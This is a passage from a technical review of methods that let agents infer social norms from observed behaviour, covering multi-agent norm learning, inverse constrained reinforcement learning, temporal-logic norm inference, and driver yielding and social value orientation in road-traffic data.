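| What the agent learns | The probability of each explicit rule | A network that predicts punishment |
| Experience needed | 300 steps for most norms | 50 million steps before the classifier's training stops |

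Oldenburg and Tan present the large difference in experience as a major advantage of their approach, but the two teams used different games and gave their agents different tasks. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents started with raw images and had to learn how to move, find food and create a norm from nothing. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer only had to work out which rules on a list its neighbours were already following. The newcomer's planning also takes more computation at each step.

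Oldenburg and Tan left sanctions out of their experiments, partly because designers can often give machines a motive to comply. They accept that sanctions matter when nobody controls the agents' motives, as with human drivers. A rebuke then gives a newcomer evidence that the norm exists as well as a reason to follow it.

### When the others are learning too

The newcomer assumes that everyone else knows the norms for certain. This was true in Oldenburg and Tan's first experiment but false in two others.

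The first of these tested whether norms could persist after the agents who brought them had died. It used six agents, two in each role, and three of them were experienced at the start. When an agent died, a newcomer with the same appearance and a 5% belief in each norm replaced it. The norm against taking apples from sparse orchards persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but all the obligations were lost even when agents lived for 600 steps.

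Obligations were harder to pass on because they applied to particular roles. A new cleaner could learn the orchard norm from all five other agents but had only one other cleaner to copy. Sampling probably made this worse, because the agents drew a new set of norms every 10 steps and abandoned any obligation that the new set didn't include. For example, a cleaner that is 80% sure of the river norm and needs to draw it twice in a row to finish the job will finish only 64% of the time. An observer who assumes that the cleaner knows the norms will take an abandoned job as evidence that there is no obligation, even though the cleaner was only unsure. The observer then becomes less likely to clean, so the next newcomer has even less to learn from.

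In the other experiment, three learners started without any experienced agents to copy, and the opposite happened. They came to believe in norms that nobody had brought. With 68 candidates at 5% each, an agent's first sample contains three or four arbitrary rules on average. The others see it following them and become more likely to try them too. These are some of the norms that emerged most often:

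| Norm | Runs in which it emerged, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Don't move if the river is more than 55% polluted | 8 |
| Egalitarians must clean the river if it is more than 30% polluted | 8 |
| Don't move when facing east | 6 |
| Don't move when facing west | 4 |

(The published table gives the first figure as 0.61%, but with 13 runs it must mean 61%.)

Only one of these norms is useful. Oldenburg and Tan think the useless ones persisted because the agents minded breaking a norm whether or not the norm was useful. They also report that the agents' beliefs converged, but their graph includes only norms that ended up with a probability of at least 95%, so some of the rise in probability was guaranteed. Because the agents all started equally ignorant, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if people with firmly opposed norms met.

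The crossing example illustrates how easily a norm can arise this way. Suppose two drivers arrive in an empty town, each thinking there is a 5% chance that stopping is the norm. The first stops to try it out. The second assumes that the first knows the local norms, so her belief rises to 49%. If she then stops too, the first driver's belief also rises to 49%, and after one more stop each, both are 95% sure. The second driver would have learned nothing from that first stop if she had known that the first driver was also a stranger.

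The drivers may not have made a mistake, though. In a norm-augmented Markov game, believing in a norm means believing that people will comply with it, and both drivers now will comply. To count as a norm under Malle and colleagues' definition, they would also have to start demanding it of each other.

Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that the assumption may be inaccurate. They keep it because otherwise each agent would have to infer what every other agent believes about the norms, which is much harder. A simpler improvement might be to give less weight to agents who have just arrived, at least where newcomers are easy to spot.

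### When one group is really two

A newcomer who pools evidence from two groups with different norms can become almost certain of something false. Suppose half of the drivers in a town follow the norm of stopping and half have never heard of it. With the same numbers, the newcomer can expect to see about 19 stops and 21 failures to stop among the first 40 drivers. Since a stop multiplies the odds by 18.6 and a failure only divides them by eight, the newcomer ends up more than 99.9% sure that the norm applies to everyone. If only 40% of drivers follow the norm, the newcomer will probably see about 15 stops and 25 failures, and become almost certain that there is no norm.

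A newcomer can learn that different groups follow different norms if it can see who belongs to which group and its candidate norms refer to group membership. Oldenburg and Tan's agents can learn different obligations for cleaners and farmers because the roles look different. But if nothing visible separates the groups, or the candidate norms leave out the feature that does, more observation only makes the newcomer more confident in the wrong norms.

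The obvious remedy is to look for the groups first. Alcaraz lists several methods that could help, such as clustering agents by their behaviour or by how they move together, but treats detecting these sub-communities as an open research question. But a learner that splits people up too readily would lose the benefit of pooling. If it put every driver in a separate group, it would have to learn each person's habits one at a time.

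### When hardly anyone wants the norm

A norm sometimes persists because of *pluralistic ignorance*. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes this as a situation in which most members of a group privately disagree with a norm but conform in public because they misjudge what the others think.

A well-known example is Prentice and Miller's 1993 study of drinking among university students, which *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022) recreates in a simulation. In September, most students privately opposed heavy drinking but thought their peers favoured it, and they drank more than they were comfortable with. By December, the men had tended to change their attitudes to fit the norm.

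Oldenburg and Tan's learner would correctly infer a norm when students drink more than they want to, because they are acting against their own interests. On Bicchieri's account, this can be a social norm even if the students are wrong about what others expect, because a social norm depends on what people believe others expect. But the learner doesn't represent what people think of a norm, so it couldn't distinguish a norm that everyone supports from one that most people would gladly drop. If it then complied with an unpopular norm, it would add to the misleading evidence that people support that norm.

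Asking people privately what they think would help here, but a group's public statements can also mislead. *Normative Modules* (2024) tests language-model newcomers in an orchard where an institution announces which harvesting behaviour it approves of. In some versions, the rest of the group ignores the institution. A newcomer who trusted the announcement would then follow a rule that nobody else does, so newcomers have to check the announcement against what the others harvest.

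## Can norms be recovered as constraints or logical formulas?

Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer chose its norms from a list of 68 that the researchers had written. A learner without a list has to construct each norm itself, and the form it gives a norm limits what that norm can express. It can include the norm in a reward function, keep it as a separate constraint alongside a known reward, or write it as a formula in temporal logic.

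### One norm in three forms

| Form | The crossing norm |
|---|---|
| Part of a reward | Each second of driving costs 1, and driving past someone who is waiting costs 10 |
| Constraint beside a known reward | Each second of driving costs 1. Never drive past someone who is waiting |
| Temporal logic | G(*waiting* → (¬*enter* U *gone*)) |

The formula means that whenever someone is waiting at the crossing, the driver mustn't enter it until that person has gone. G stands for "always", U for "until", ¬ for "not" and the arrow for "if … then". *Waiting* is true when someone is waiting at the crossing, *enter* when the car enters it, and *gone* when the person has crossed or walked away.

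The three versions lead to different behaviour. Under the reward, a driver who would lose more than 10 seconds by stopping should drive on. The constraint requires the driver to stop regardless of the delay. The formula is equally strict, but it can also depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the pedestrian steps behind a parked van for a moment. If the learner describes each situation only by what is visible, its description no longer includes anyone waiting, so neither the reward nor the constraint gives the driver a reason to stay put. The formula still requires the driver to wait, because the pedestrian hasn't gone.

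### Folding the norm into a reward

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, applies noisy rationality to whole routes:

P(route) = exp(β × reward of the route) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(β × reward) over every route, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the seconds spent on the road and the number of waiting pedestrians the driver passes. The learning algorithm starts with initial weights, predicts the average value of each feature, compares it with the average in people's actual behaviour, and adjusts the weights until the two match. Many patterns of behaviour would match the observed averages, so the method picks the most random one to avoid adding regularities the data don't support.

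In the earlier example, stopping delayed a driver by 6 seconds, β was 0.5 per second, and drivers who accepted the norm stopped 88% of the time. A learner that starts with no penalty for passing a pedestrian would predict that 95% of these drivers carry on. It raises the penalty until, at 10 seconds, its predictions match the observed 88%.

However, a reward of 10 for stopping would fit just as well at this crossing. A car that adopted that reward would gain the equivalent of 4 seconds each time it stopped, so it might seek out pedestrians to stop for.

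A single reward function also blends all the norms. In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues instead learn one reward function for each norm, plus a network that estimates how much each norm matters in the current context. Their example is a waiter at a simulated party who is heading for the kitchen but should serve guests who want something and avoid disturbing the rest. Separating the norms keeps the computation manageable because it grows linearly with the number of norms, whereas the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with the number of guests.

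### Looking for the routes nobody takes

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the reward fixed and look for the prohibition that best explains what people do. Like the methods that compare plans, theirs uses what people could have done instead, but it also accounts for how attractive each alternative was.

They use the maximum-entropy formula, except that a route that breaks a constraint has a probability of zero. For *N* observed routes that all comply with a set of constraints *C*, the probability of seeing them is

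P(observed routes | *C*) = product of exp(reward of each route) / Z(*C*)^*N*

with β absorbed into the reward. Adding a constraint can't change the rewards of the observed routes. It can only reduce Z(*C*), the sum over the routes that are still allowed. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any route that somebody took.

In a toy example, a town is a 3-by-3 grid of squares, with a park in the middle and streets in the other eight squares. People walk from the middle of the west side to the middle of the east side, one square at a time and without diagonal steps. If they never visit a square twice, they have nine possible routes. The route straight across the park takes two steps, six routes take four, and two take six. With a reward of −1 per step and β at 1, the observer expects 54% of people to go straight across and about 7% to take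 each four-step route.

Now one person walks round the park by the northern street. That rules out any ban on the northern squares. These are the remaining candidates:

| Banned square | Share of expected walks it removes | Probability of the observed route afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% |
| Park | 85% | 50% |
| Middle of the southern street | 24% | 10% |
| South-west corner | 16% | 9% |
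| South-east corner | 16% | 9% |

The park ranks well above the other candidates because the most attractive route goes through it. This ranking is the main improvement over an earlier method by Chou and colleagues, which found every place that better routes passed through and the demonstrators avoided, but had no principled way to choose among them.

Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. This is much faster than trying every combination, and two constraints chosen this way remove at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair. The guaranteed percentage falls as more constraints are added, but never below about 63%.

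The learner also needs a rule for when to stop adding constraints, or it will ban everything it hasn't seen anyone do. One formulation in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) penalises each extra constraint. Scobee and Sastry stop when another constraint would hardly improve the match between predicted and observed routes. They measure the match by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

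That rule doesn't stop the observer in the small town from inferring a false norm. Once the park is off limits, the northern and southern routes are equally likely, so banning a southern square would raise the probability of the observed northern route from 50% to 100%. This would reduce the divergence by 0.69, far more than the 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry required in their main results. So after watching one person, the observer would conclude that people mustn't use the southern street. The observer would correct this mistake as soon as somebody walked that way, and the chance of ten people in a row going north is about 1 in 1,000.

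Their own simulation shows the same tendency. Walkers crossed a 9-by-9 grid with several kinds of constraint, and the method inferred false constraints less often with more demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, it found a forbidden type of square, a forbidden action and forbidden individual squares. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because walkers heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely move that way even without the ban.

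Scobee and Sastry's method also worked on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers first learned a reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle, then looked for constraints that would explain the new routes. The method detected an obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares as constraints, but this made all of them unlikely to be visited. It also marked three squares where there was nothing.

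The method doesn't distinguish norms from obstacles or other physical limits. In Scobee and Sastry's description of a car, a speed limit of 100 km/h and an engine too weak to accelerate faster than 4 m/s² are both constraints.

### When the reward is wrong

Constraint inference usually assumes that the learner knows the reward, as *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* states. If the assumed reward leaves out something people care about, the learner can mistake their preference for a prohibition.

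For example, suppose the small town has no norm, but the grass is muddy, and people dislike stepping on it as much as taking five extra steps. About 96% will go round, and there is a 68% chance that ten in a row will. An observer who counts only steps would put the chance of this without a ban at about 1 in 220 million. Seeing more walkers wouldn't help the observer much, because the mud affects all of them. An occasional walker who didn't mind the mud would help, since Scobee and Sastry's method rejects any constraint that even one demonstration breaks.

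The observer can also make the opposite mistake. If the observer learns the reward from people who already follow the norm, the reward may include a large penalty for walking on grass, which would leave nothing for a constraint to explain. The volunteers' experiment avoided this because the researchers had recordings from before the obstacle was there. The nearest equivalent for a norm would be recordings from a similar town without it, but people there might also differ in how much they mind mud.

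None of the experiments in this section deliberately gives the learner a wrong reward to see how many false constraints it infers. This test would be easy to run in simulation, and it is important because nobody knows a real pedestrian's exact reward.

### Constraints that people sometimes break

Scobee and Sastry's strict treatment of violations is a serious problem for norms, since one child running across the grass would stop the observer from ever learning the rule. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, replace each ban with a penalty:

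reward with norms = known reward − penalty

Their method uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find the penalties that make the demonstrations most probable. These penalties are mathematically a reward, but the learner stores them separately from the goal. In the crossing example, the penalty would again be 10 seconds.

To compare penalties with bans, Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty into a probability that the constraint is real, based on the penalty's size relative to the typical spread of rewards. A penalty equal to that spread gives 50%, but a penalty of zero still gives 27%, so the figures are more useful for ranking constraints than as literal probabilities.

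On Scobee and Sastry's grid, a constraint counted as real if its probability was at least 60%. With this threshold, the method reproduced the demonstrators' behaviour about as well as the older method did, without producing more false constraints. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), an earlier paper on the same method, reports that it did better than existing methods when there were few demonstrations.

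The method also worked in grids where 10% of moves went in a random direction. However, the constraints in these tests were only nominally soft. The penalty was 50 points for breaking one and 4 for an ordinary move, so a walker would make a detour of up to twelve moves to avoid a breach. We can therefore learn little from these results about norms that people break whenever it is convenient.

Other researchers have extended constraint inference to situations too complex to represent as a grid. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's formulation. Later methods of this kind typically alternate between training an agent to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraints and adjusting those constraints to penalise whatever the agent does that the demonstrators don't. Representing the constraints with a neural network allows for continuous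 positions and speeds, but doesn't produce a rule that people can read. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* does most of the computation in advance so that a robot can work out in real time why another agent has unexpectedly changed course, but only if the robot already knows how that agent moves and what it wants.

### Norms that depend on the past

Many norms depend on earlier events, such as who arrived first or whether somebody gave permission. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) gives the example of a robot that looks after a sick person, who occasionally signals that they want care or no longer want it. The robot should provide care only if the last signal was a yes, but most of the time there is no signal, and nothing in the current situation shows what the last one was.

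A reward that depends only on the current situation can't represent this norm. The norm requires the robot to behave differently in two situations that look identical, but the best policy for such a reward always treats them the same.

Kasenberg and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation. At each step, each signal had a 10% chance of appearing. A robot that knew the norm gave 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, and a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned a reward from them. In each of 500 trials, a robot using the learned reward chose the wrong action in 30–70% of steps. With two actions to choose from, random choice would have been wrong about half the time.

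Inverse reinforcement learning might work well if the designers added the last signal to the description of the situation. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that the designers would need to know in advance which parts of the past matter, and that knowing this is almost the same as knowing the norm. They consider it impractical to include the entire past, because no situation would ever occur twice.

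A temporal-logic formula solves the problem because a computer can translate it into an *automaton*, a simple device that tracks only the parts of the past that matter to the formula. For the care robot, the automaton would record whether the last signal was a yes or a no.

In 2017, Kasenberg and Scheutz developed a method that finds formulas by scoring candidates on two criteria. The first is length, with shorter formulas scoring better. The second compares how badly the demonstrators violate the formula with how badly an agent acting at random would. The severity of a violation is the smallest number of moments one would have to ignore for the formula to hold, with later moments counting for less. For instance, "never stand on the grass" scores well if the demonstrators never do so and a random agent often would. "Never fly" scores badly because a random agent wouldn't violate it either.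 The method searches by genetic programming, which repeatedly modifies and recombines the best formulas found so far.

Comparing people's behaviour with random behaviour can't separate a norm from a goal. Commuters reach their offices far more often than random wanderers do, so "eventually reach the office" would also score well as a norm. Scobee and Sastry's method can separate the two because it compares people with somebody who has the same goal but no constraint, but the goal must be known beforehand.

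In another experiment, Kasenberg and colleagues applied norm inference to agents that had no norms and only wanted to maximise randomly chosen rewards on a 4-by-4 grid. Over 50 trials, robots that followed the inferred "norms" often earned nearly as much reward as the agents they had learned from. Kasenberg and colleagues count this in favour of norm inference, since it can help predict behaviour even when its assumptions are false. But the result also means that the method will infer norms for agents that have none.

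They didn't report using norm inference on the care task. They say it could find the rule in principle, but the search would take a long time because the formula is complex. The experiments therefore show that one kind of reward learning fails at this type of task, but not that norm inference succeeds.

### When norms conflict

An ambulance comes up behind a driver who has stopped at a crossing. She can get out of its way only by driving over the crossing, where a pedestrian is waiting. Whatever she does breaks a norm, and her choice is evidence of which norm matters more to her.

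Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, estimate the importance of norms from such choices. Each norm is a temporal-logic formula with a weight, and an agent tries to minimise

*w*₁ × violation of norm 1 + *w*₂ × violation of norm 2 + …

The learner adjusts the weights until a noisily rational agent with those weights would behave like the demonstrator. In the test, an agent started in the bottom-left corner of a 3-by-3 grid. One norm required it to be in the top-left "good" cell at all times, and the other forbade it from being in the "bad" cell directly between its starting cell and the good cell. Moves went in the wrong direction 20% of the time, so even walking past the bad cell was risky.

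| What the demonstrator does | True weights (be in the good cell, avoid the bad cell) | Recovered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight through the bad cell | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Goes round through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.32, 0.67 |
| Goes round by the far side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.08, 0.90 |
| Gives up on the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.93 |

In the first three cases, an agent with the recovered weights behaved exactly like the demonstrator. The weights are less accurate because many sets of weights produce the same behaviour. For example, the agent goes through the centre whenever avoiding the bad cell is between about 1.8 and 9.5 times as important as being in the good one.

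In the last row, the learner gave a weight of 0.07 to "never be in the good cell", one of two false candidates that were the opposites of the real norms. The demonstrator had a norm in favour of being in that cell but stayed away because the trip was too risky, and the learner treated this as evidence of a norm against being there. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that their setting for β caused the error. An observer of people could make the same error about a norm that a stronger one always overrides.

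The learner needs a complete list of candidate norms, and its running time grows exponentially with their number. Kasenberg and Scheutz admit that this makes it impractical for real systems. It also measures a breach by how long it lasts, which they accept is probably wrong for real moral norms. A collision at a crossing, for instance, is serious but lasts only a moment.

### Learning formulas without templates

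Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, combine the search for missing high-reward behaviour with temporal logic. The name stands for inverse logic-constraint learning. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. A genetic algorithm looks for a formula that all the demonstrations satisfy and as many of the learner's own past attempts as possible violate, with a penalty for long formulas.
2. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible while obeying the new formula.

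If the agent finds a rewarding shortcut that the experts never take, the next formula should rule it out. The process ran for up to five rounds. The algorithm can build formulas of any structure, whereas many earlier methods only filled in the blanks of a template.

Cho and colleagues tested ILCL on four simulated tasks, with 20 demonstrations for each of the first two and 100 for each of the others. They give one learned formula per task and show how often agents that obeyed it broke the true rule in new surroundings:

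| True rule | Runs that broke it | Reward, compared with the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoid red areas, and avoid blue ones until reaching green | 1.3% | 83% |
| Visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% | 69% |
| Press a roller firmly on the ground between two points, and don't touch the ground elsewhere | 0% | 97% |
| Keep a peg in contact with the hole and the gripper at the right stages while inserting it | 11.2% | 95% |

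These figures measure the formulas alone, because Cho and colleagues left out every run in which the agent violated the formula it had learned. With those runs included, the violation rate for the peg task in new surroundings was 63.3%. Most of the violations were tiny, and a violation at a single step counts as a failure, but an agent that has learned the right rule evidently won't always follow it. The five rival methods did much worse overall. In new surroundings, all of them had violation rates above 85.9%, except for one method on the roller task, where the agent often got stuck at the starting point.

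Three of those competing methods can't represent rules about order, so their failure isn't surprising. The experts also never broke the rules, and ILCL rejects any formula that a single demonstration violates, so the child on the grass is as much a problem for it as for Scobee and Sastry's method. The rules weren't social norms, either. Still, the peg rule worked outside the simulation. A real robot arm inserted pegs into holes tilted at angles it hadn't encountered in training, after four hours of practice for each angle.

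The learned formulas are also open to inspection, which can reveal errors that the scores don't. In the first task, the true rule has the form

(always avoid red) and (avoid blue until green)

but ILCL learned

(always avoid red, and avoid blue) until green

The two are nearly equivalent, but an agent that starts on green has already satisfied the second, so it could then drive into a red area. Somebody who can read temporal logic could notice this and fix it by moving a bracket, which would be impossible with a neural network. For people who can't, a formula with several nested "untils" may not be much clearer than the network.

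### Rules with exceptions

Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, use a different kind of logic to learn norms that can override each other. Symplex relies on inductive logic programming, which generalises from examples to rules with the help of background concepts. In a traffic simulator, a learning car first finds a move that its current policy favours but the experts never make. The system then looks for a general rule that would forbid this move, adds a penalty for breaking the rule, and lets the car learn again. Two of the resulting rules, put into words, are:

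- A move is invalid if it would take the car off the road.
- A move is invalid if the car is at a junction and the light is red.

Deane and Ray then gave Symplex demonstrations in which experts briefly left the road to avoid a pothole. Symplex learned a new rule against driving into the pothole. It gives newer rules larger penalties, so the car leaves the road, which has the smaller penalty, and continues to its goal. If staying on the road were an absolute constraint, the car couldn't get past the pothole.

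This produces the right exception here, but the order in which a learner discovers norms needn't reflect their importance. A car that learned to stop for pedestrians before it learned to keep to its lane might get the priorities backwards. Estimating weights from what people do when norms conflict, as Kasenberg and Scheutz do, seems safer but is much slower.

Symplex also lets a person reject a proposed rule or suggest an example that would expose an exception. Deane and Ray think this would speed up learning. Their three-page paper demonstrates that the idea can work, but it has no success rates or comparisons with other methods to show how well it works.

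### Vocabulary and transfer

In the small town, "don't enter the middle square" and "don't walk on the grass" fit people's routes equally well, but only the second is useful in another park. Whether a norm transfers can therefore depend more on the learner's vocabulary than on whether the norm is expressed as a reward, a constraint or a formula.

Glazier and colleagues' learner had 92 features: 81 positions, 8 directions of movement and 3 colour categories. They then moved the start, the goal and the coloured squares to make 50 new grids. On average, a learner that kept its old penalties learned faster on these grids and ended up with a higher reward than one that started from scratch. Penalties for colours and directions could still apply in the new grids, but penalties for particular positions were presumably useless.

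A readable rule can still apply to only one place. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, trained one network to recognise places that experts visit. If a place was attractive but the network did not recognise it, they treated it as probably forbidden. A second network then turned these places into a logical rule. The method should tolerate a few violations, since rare visits hardly affect the first network. In a preliminary test, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas was 86% of their combined area. But the rule consisted of limits on two map coordinates, so it would not transfer to a different map.

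Designers usually supply the better vocabularies, which can already contain much of the answer. Cho and colleagues gave every method the features that the true rules used, such as the distance to the nearest red area. Symplex had a built-in concept for being just in front of a pothole. A learner without a concept for a waiting pedestrian couldn't express the crossing norm. If most pedestrians were on their way to school, it might instead learn "stop at this crossing between eight and nine".

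A norm is easiest to transfer to a new goal when the learner has kept it separate from the old goal, because the learner can then combine the norm with a new reward and make a new plan. Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed that the demonstrators don't need to share the machine's goal. In a simulated burning warehouse, a robot's job was to spend time at a particular spot. In ten demonstrations, humans ignored that spot and headed for lost workers instead. The robot learned a second reward from these demonstrations. With a weight of 0.1 on that reward and 0.9 on its own job, it both rescued people and did its work. The designers had to choose the weights, because people who ignore the job can't show how much of it they would give up to save someone.

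## What have these methods learned from road traffic?

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated agents and small experiments. Road traffic provides far more data, because researchers have filmed real traffic and measured each vehicle's position and speed many times a second. These recordings show what drivers did but not why, so it is unclear how much they can reveal about norms.

### Two people, one piece of road

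Suppose a car is approaching a crossing just as a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. In *Defining interactions*, Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020) call this a *space-sharing conflict*, a situation in which an onlooker could reasonably conclude that two or more road users intend to be in the same place at the same time in the near future. The road users needn't be about to crash. The definition already relies on goal recognition, since the onlooker has to infer where each road user is going.

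When two road users are in conflict, one of them usually yields. This is the clearest case on the road of someone setting a goal aside, because the goal is often obvious, the delay can be measured in seconds, and the recording shows who benefited. *Naturalistic yielding behavior of drivers at an unsignalized intersection* (2023) uses drone recordings of a zebra crossing in Aachen, Germany. It compares drivers who met a pedestrian or cyclist with a baseline of drivers who went through the same junction without meeting anyone.

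Norms help road users predict who will yield. *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) simulated two cars approaching an intersection. The cars were more likely to resolve the conflict if each expected the other to follow priority rules, but this expectation could cause a collision if the other car broke them. The researchers supplied the rules, so the cars didn't have to infer them.

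Priority rules are also harder to model than rules such as speed limits. An observer can tell whether a driver is speeding by watching that driver alone, but judging whether a driver failed to give way also requires knowing what the other driver was doing. A car in this model therefore has to predict the other driver's behaviour again for every plan it considers.

### Law, custom and avoiding a crash

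A driver may yield to obey the law, to follow local custom, or to avoid a crash. These motives often coincide, but some situations make it possible to tell them apart.

| Reason for yielding | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Stopping for a pedestrian at a German zebra crossing | Drivers stop less often at similar places where pedestrians have no legal priority |
| Custom | Making room for a car that is joining the motorway | Many drivers yield although they have priority and are in no danger |
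| Avoiding a crash | Braking for a car that has already cut in | Drivers yield only when a collision is close |

The Aachen recordings can show how much drivers slowed down, but the law already requires them to stop for pedestrians at a zebra crossing. The law doesn't give the same priority to cyclists who ride across. Comparing how drivers treat the two groups might therefore help separate the effects of law and custom, if the analysis allowed for cyclists' higher speed.

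Lane changes are better for studying custom, because the driver changing lanes normally has to wait for a gap. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) found 36 suitable conflicts in recordings of the US-101 motorway in California, and the other driver yielded in 16 of them. The law probably doesn't explain most of these yields, but some drivers may have slowed down to avoid a collision. The sample is also small, because the 976 video frames that the study treats as separate examples are a tenth of a second apart and cover less than 100 seconds of driving.

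Places without signs or signals are useful for a similar reason. Schumann and colleagues cite research suggesting that road users adapt to each other mainly there, and depend on each other less where a sign or signal determines who goes first.

Researchers can compare a written rule with what people do. Zöllner (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, measured how far road users depart from traffic rules, and argues that people bend the rules slightly to keep traffic flowing. If most drivers on a road depart from a rule in the same way, they may be following a custom that conflicts with it, or they may just be in a hurry.

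Self-interest can produce rule-like behaviour. Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, trained simulated drivers to reach their destinations quickly without colliding. The drivers developed seven behaviours that resemble road rules, including keeping to lanes and obeying traffic signals, although nothing rewarded them for following rules as such. These behaviours depended on crowded roads and imperfect perception. An observer who saw only the behaviour could easily conclude that the drivers were following norms for their own sake.

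Sanctions would help identify norms, but recordings of positions and speeds leave out honking, angry gestures and waves of thanks. The recordings can therefore show that a driver failed to yield, but they rarely show whether anyone objected.

### Yielding as concern for the other driver

Many researchers explain yielding without norms, by assuming that drivers care about one another to different degrees. *Social value orientation*, or SVO, is a measure from social psychology of how people weigh their own benefit against other people's. Schwarting and colleagues applied it to self-driving cars in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). It describes each driver by an angle α:

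total reward = cos α × own reward + sin α × other's reward

At 0°, the driver cares only about herself. At 45°, she gives both rewards equal weight, and at 90° she cares only about the other driver. A negative angle means she wants the other driver to do badly.

Suppose a man is waiting to join the road from a side street. Letting him in would delay the driver on the main road by 3 seconds and save him 8. The value to her of letting him in, relative to driving on, is −3 cos α + 8 sin α, which is positive if α is above about 21°. The probabilities in the table come from the noisy rationality model with β set to 1 per second.

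| Her angle | Value to her of letting him in | Probability that she does |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −3.0 | 5% |
| 20° | −0.1 | 48% |
| 45° | 3.5 | 97% |
| 90° | 8.0 | More than 99.9% |

An observer can infer her angle from what she does. If angles of 0° (selfish), 45° (fair) and 90° (selfless) were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities after she lets him in are 2%, 48% and 50%. Seeing her yield once therefore nearly rules out pure selfishness, but it hardly helps to distinguish fairness from selflessness. For that, the observer would need to see what she does when she would lose more by yielding than he would gain.

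### Estimating the angle from real traffic

Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, estimate this angle to predict where nearby cars will go. Their system works in two stages:

1. It looks at the last three seconds of a car's movement and uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the driver's angle. As new movements arrive, it updates the estimate by Bayes' rule.
2. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plausible path step by step, predicts the next five seconds. It takes into account the estimated angle, the car's past movement and the observing car's own planned route.

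The researchers used recordings of two American motorways, US-101 and I-80, and the German highD dataset, which covers 110,000 vehicles. The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and actual positions.

| Version | American motorways | German motorways |
|---|---|---|
| No SVO and no information about the observing car's plan | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Every driver at 0° | 0.33 | 0.30 |
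| Every driver at 45° | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Every driver at 90° | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Angle estimated for each driver | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Best rival system | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Estimating each driver's angle improves the predictions by only 3 or 4 centimetres over assuming that everyone is at 45°. The improvement also doesn't show that the angles measure how much drivers care about each other, because nobody asked the drivers about their concern for others or tested it in another way.

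An example from I-80 raises further doubts. A car travelling at 16 metres per second is trying to merge into a lane where another car is doing 7. The system initially estimates that both drivers are selfish. Its estimate for the second driver rises to about 135° during the merge, then falls to about 22° afterwards. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a driver who becomes strongly altruistic and then goes back to looking after himself.

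An angle of 135° is hard to take literally. Its cosine is negative, so the formula implies that this driver prefers to be worse off, yet he had hardly changed his speed. The estimate for the merging driver also rises to about 135°, even as she speeds up on the clear road ahead.

The rapid change is some evidence of a norm, though. A person's general concern for others is unlikely to appear and disappear within seconds, and Zhou and colleagues themselves assume that it stays constant during a short interaction. A norm of making room for a merging car would apply only during the merge. But slow traffic ahead of the second car might also explain the pattern, so this one example can't establish that there was a norm.

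### What the angle leaves out

A completely selfish driver who follows a norm can look generous. Suppose the driver on the main road has an SVO angle of 0°, but her town has a norm of letting one car in, and breaking it would be as bad for her as losing 10 seconds. She will let the man in more than 99% of the time. An observer who knows about SVO but not the norm will conclude that she cares about him.

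The observer can tell the two explanations apart only by changing the situation. The table gives the probability that each driver lets another car in. Yielding always delays the driver by 3 seconds.

| Situation | Driver at 45°, no norm | Selfish driver who follows the norm |
|---|---|---|
| One car is waiting, and would save 8 seconds | 97% | More than 99% |
| One car is waiting, and would save only 2 seconds | 33% | More than 99% |
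| She has just let one car in, and the next would save 8 seconds | 97% | 5% |

A driver's concern for others depends on how much the other person gains, whereas this norm depends on whether she has already let somebody in. Most real drivers presumably have some concern for others and follow some norms, so their behaviour would fall between these two columns.

Unlike a shared norm, SVO can represent that some drivers are more considerate than others on the same road. It also needs very little data about each person. But, like IGP2, it starts again with every driver. An observer could use the average angle of earlier drivers as a prior for the next one, but then couldn't distinguish a town of kind people from a town with a strict norm.

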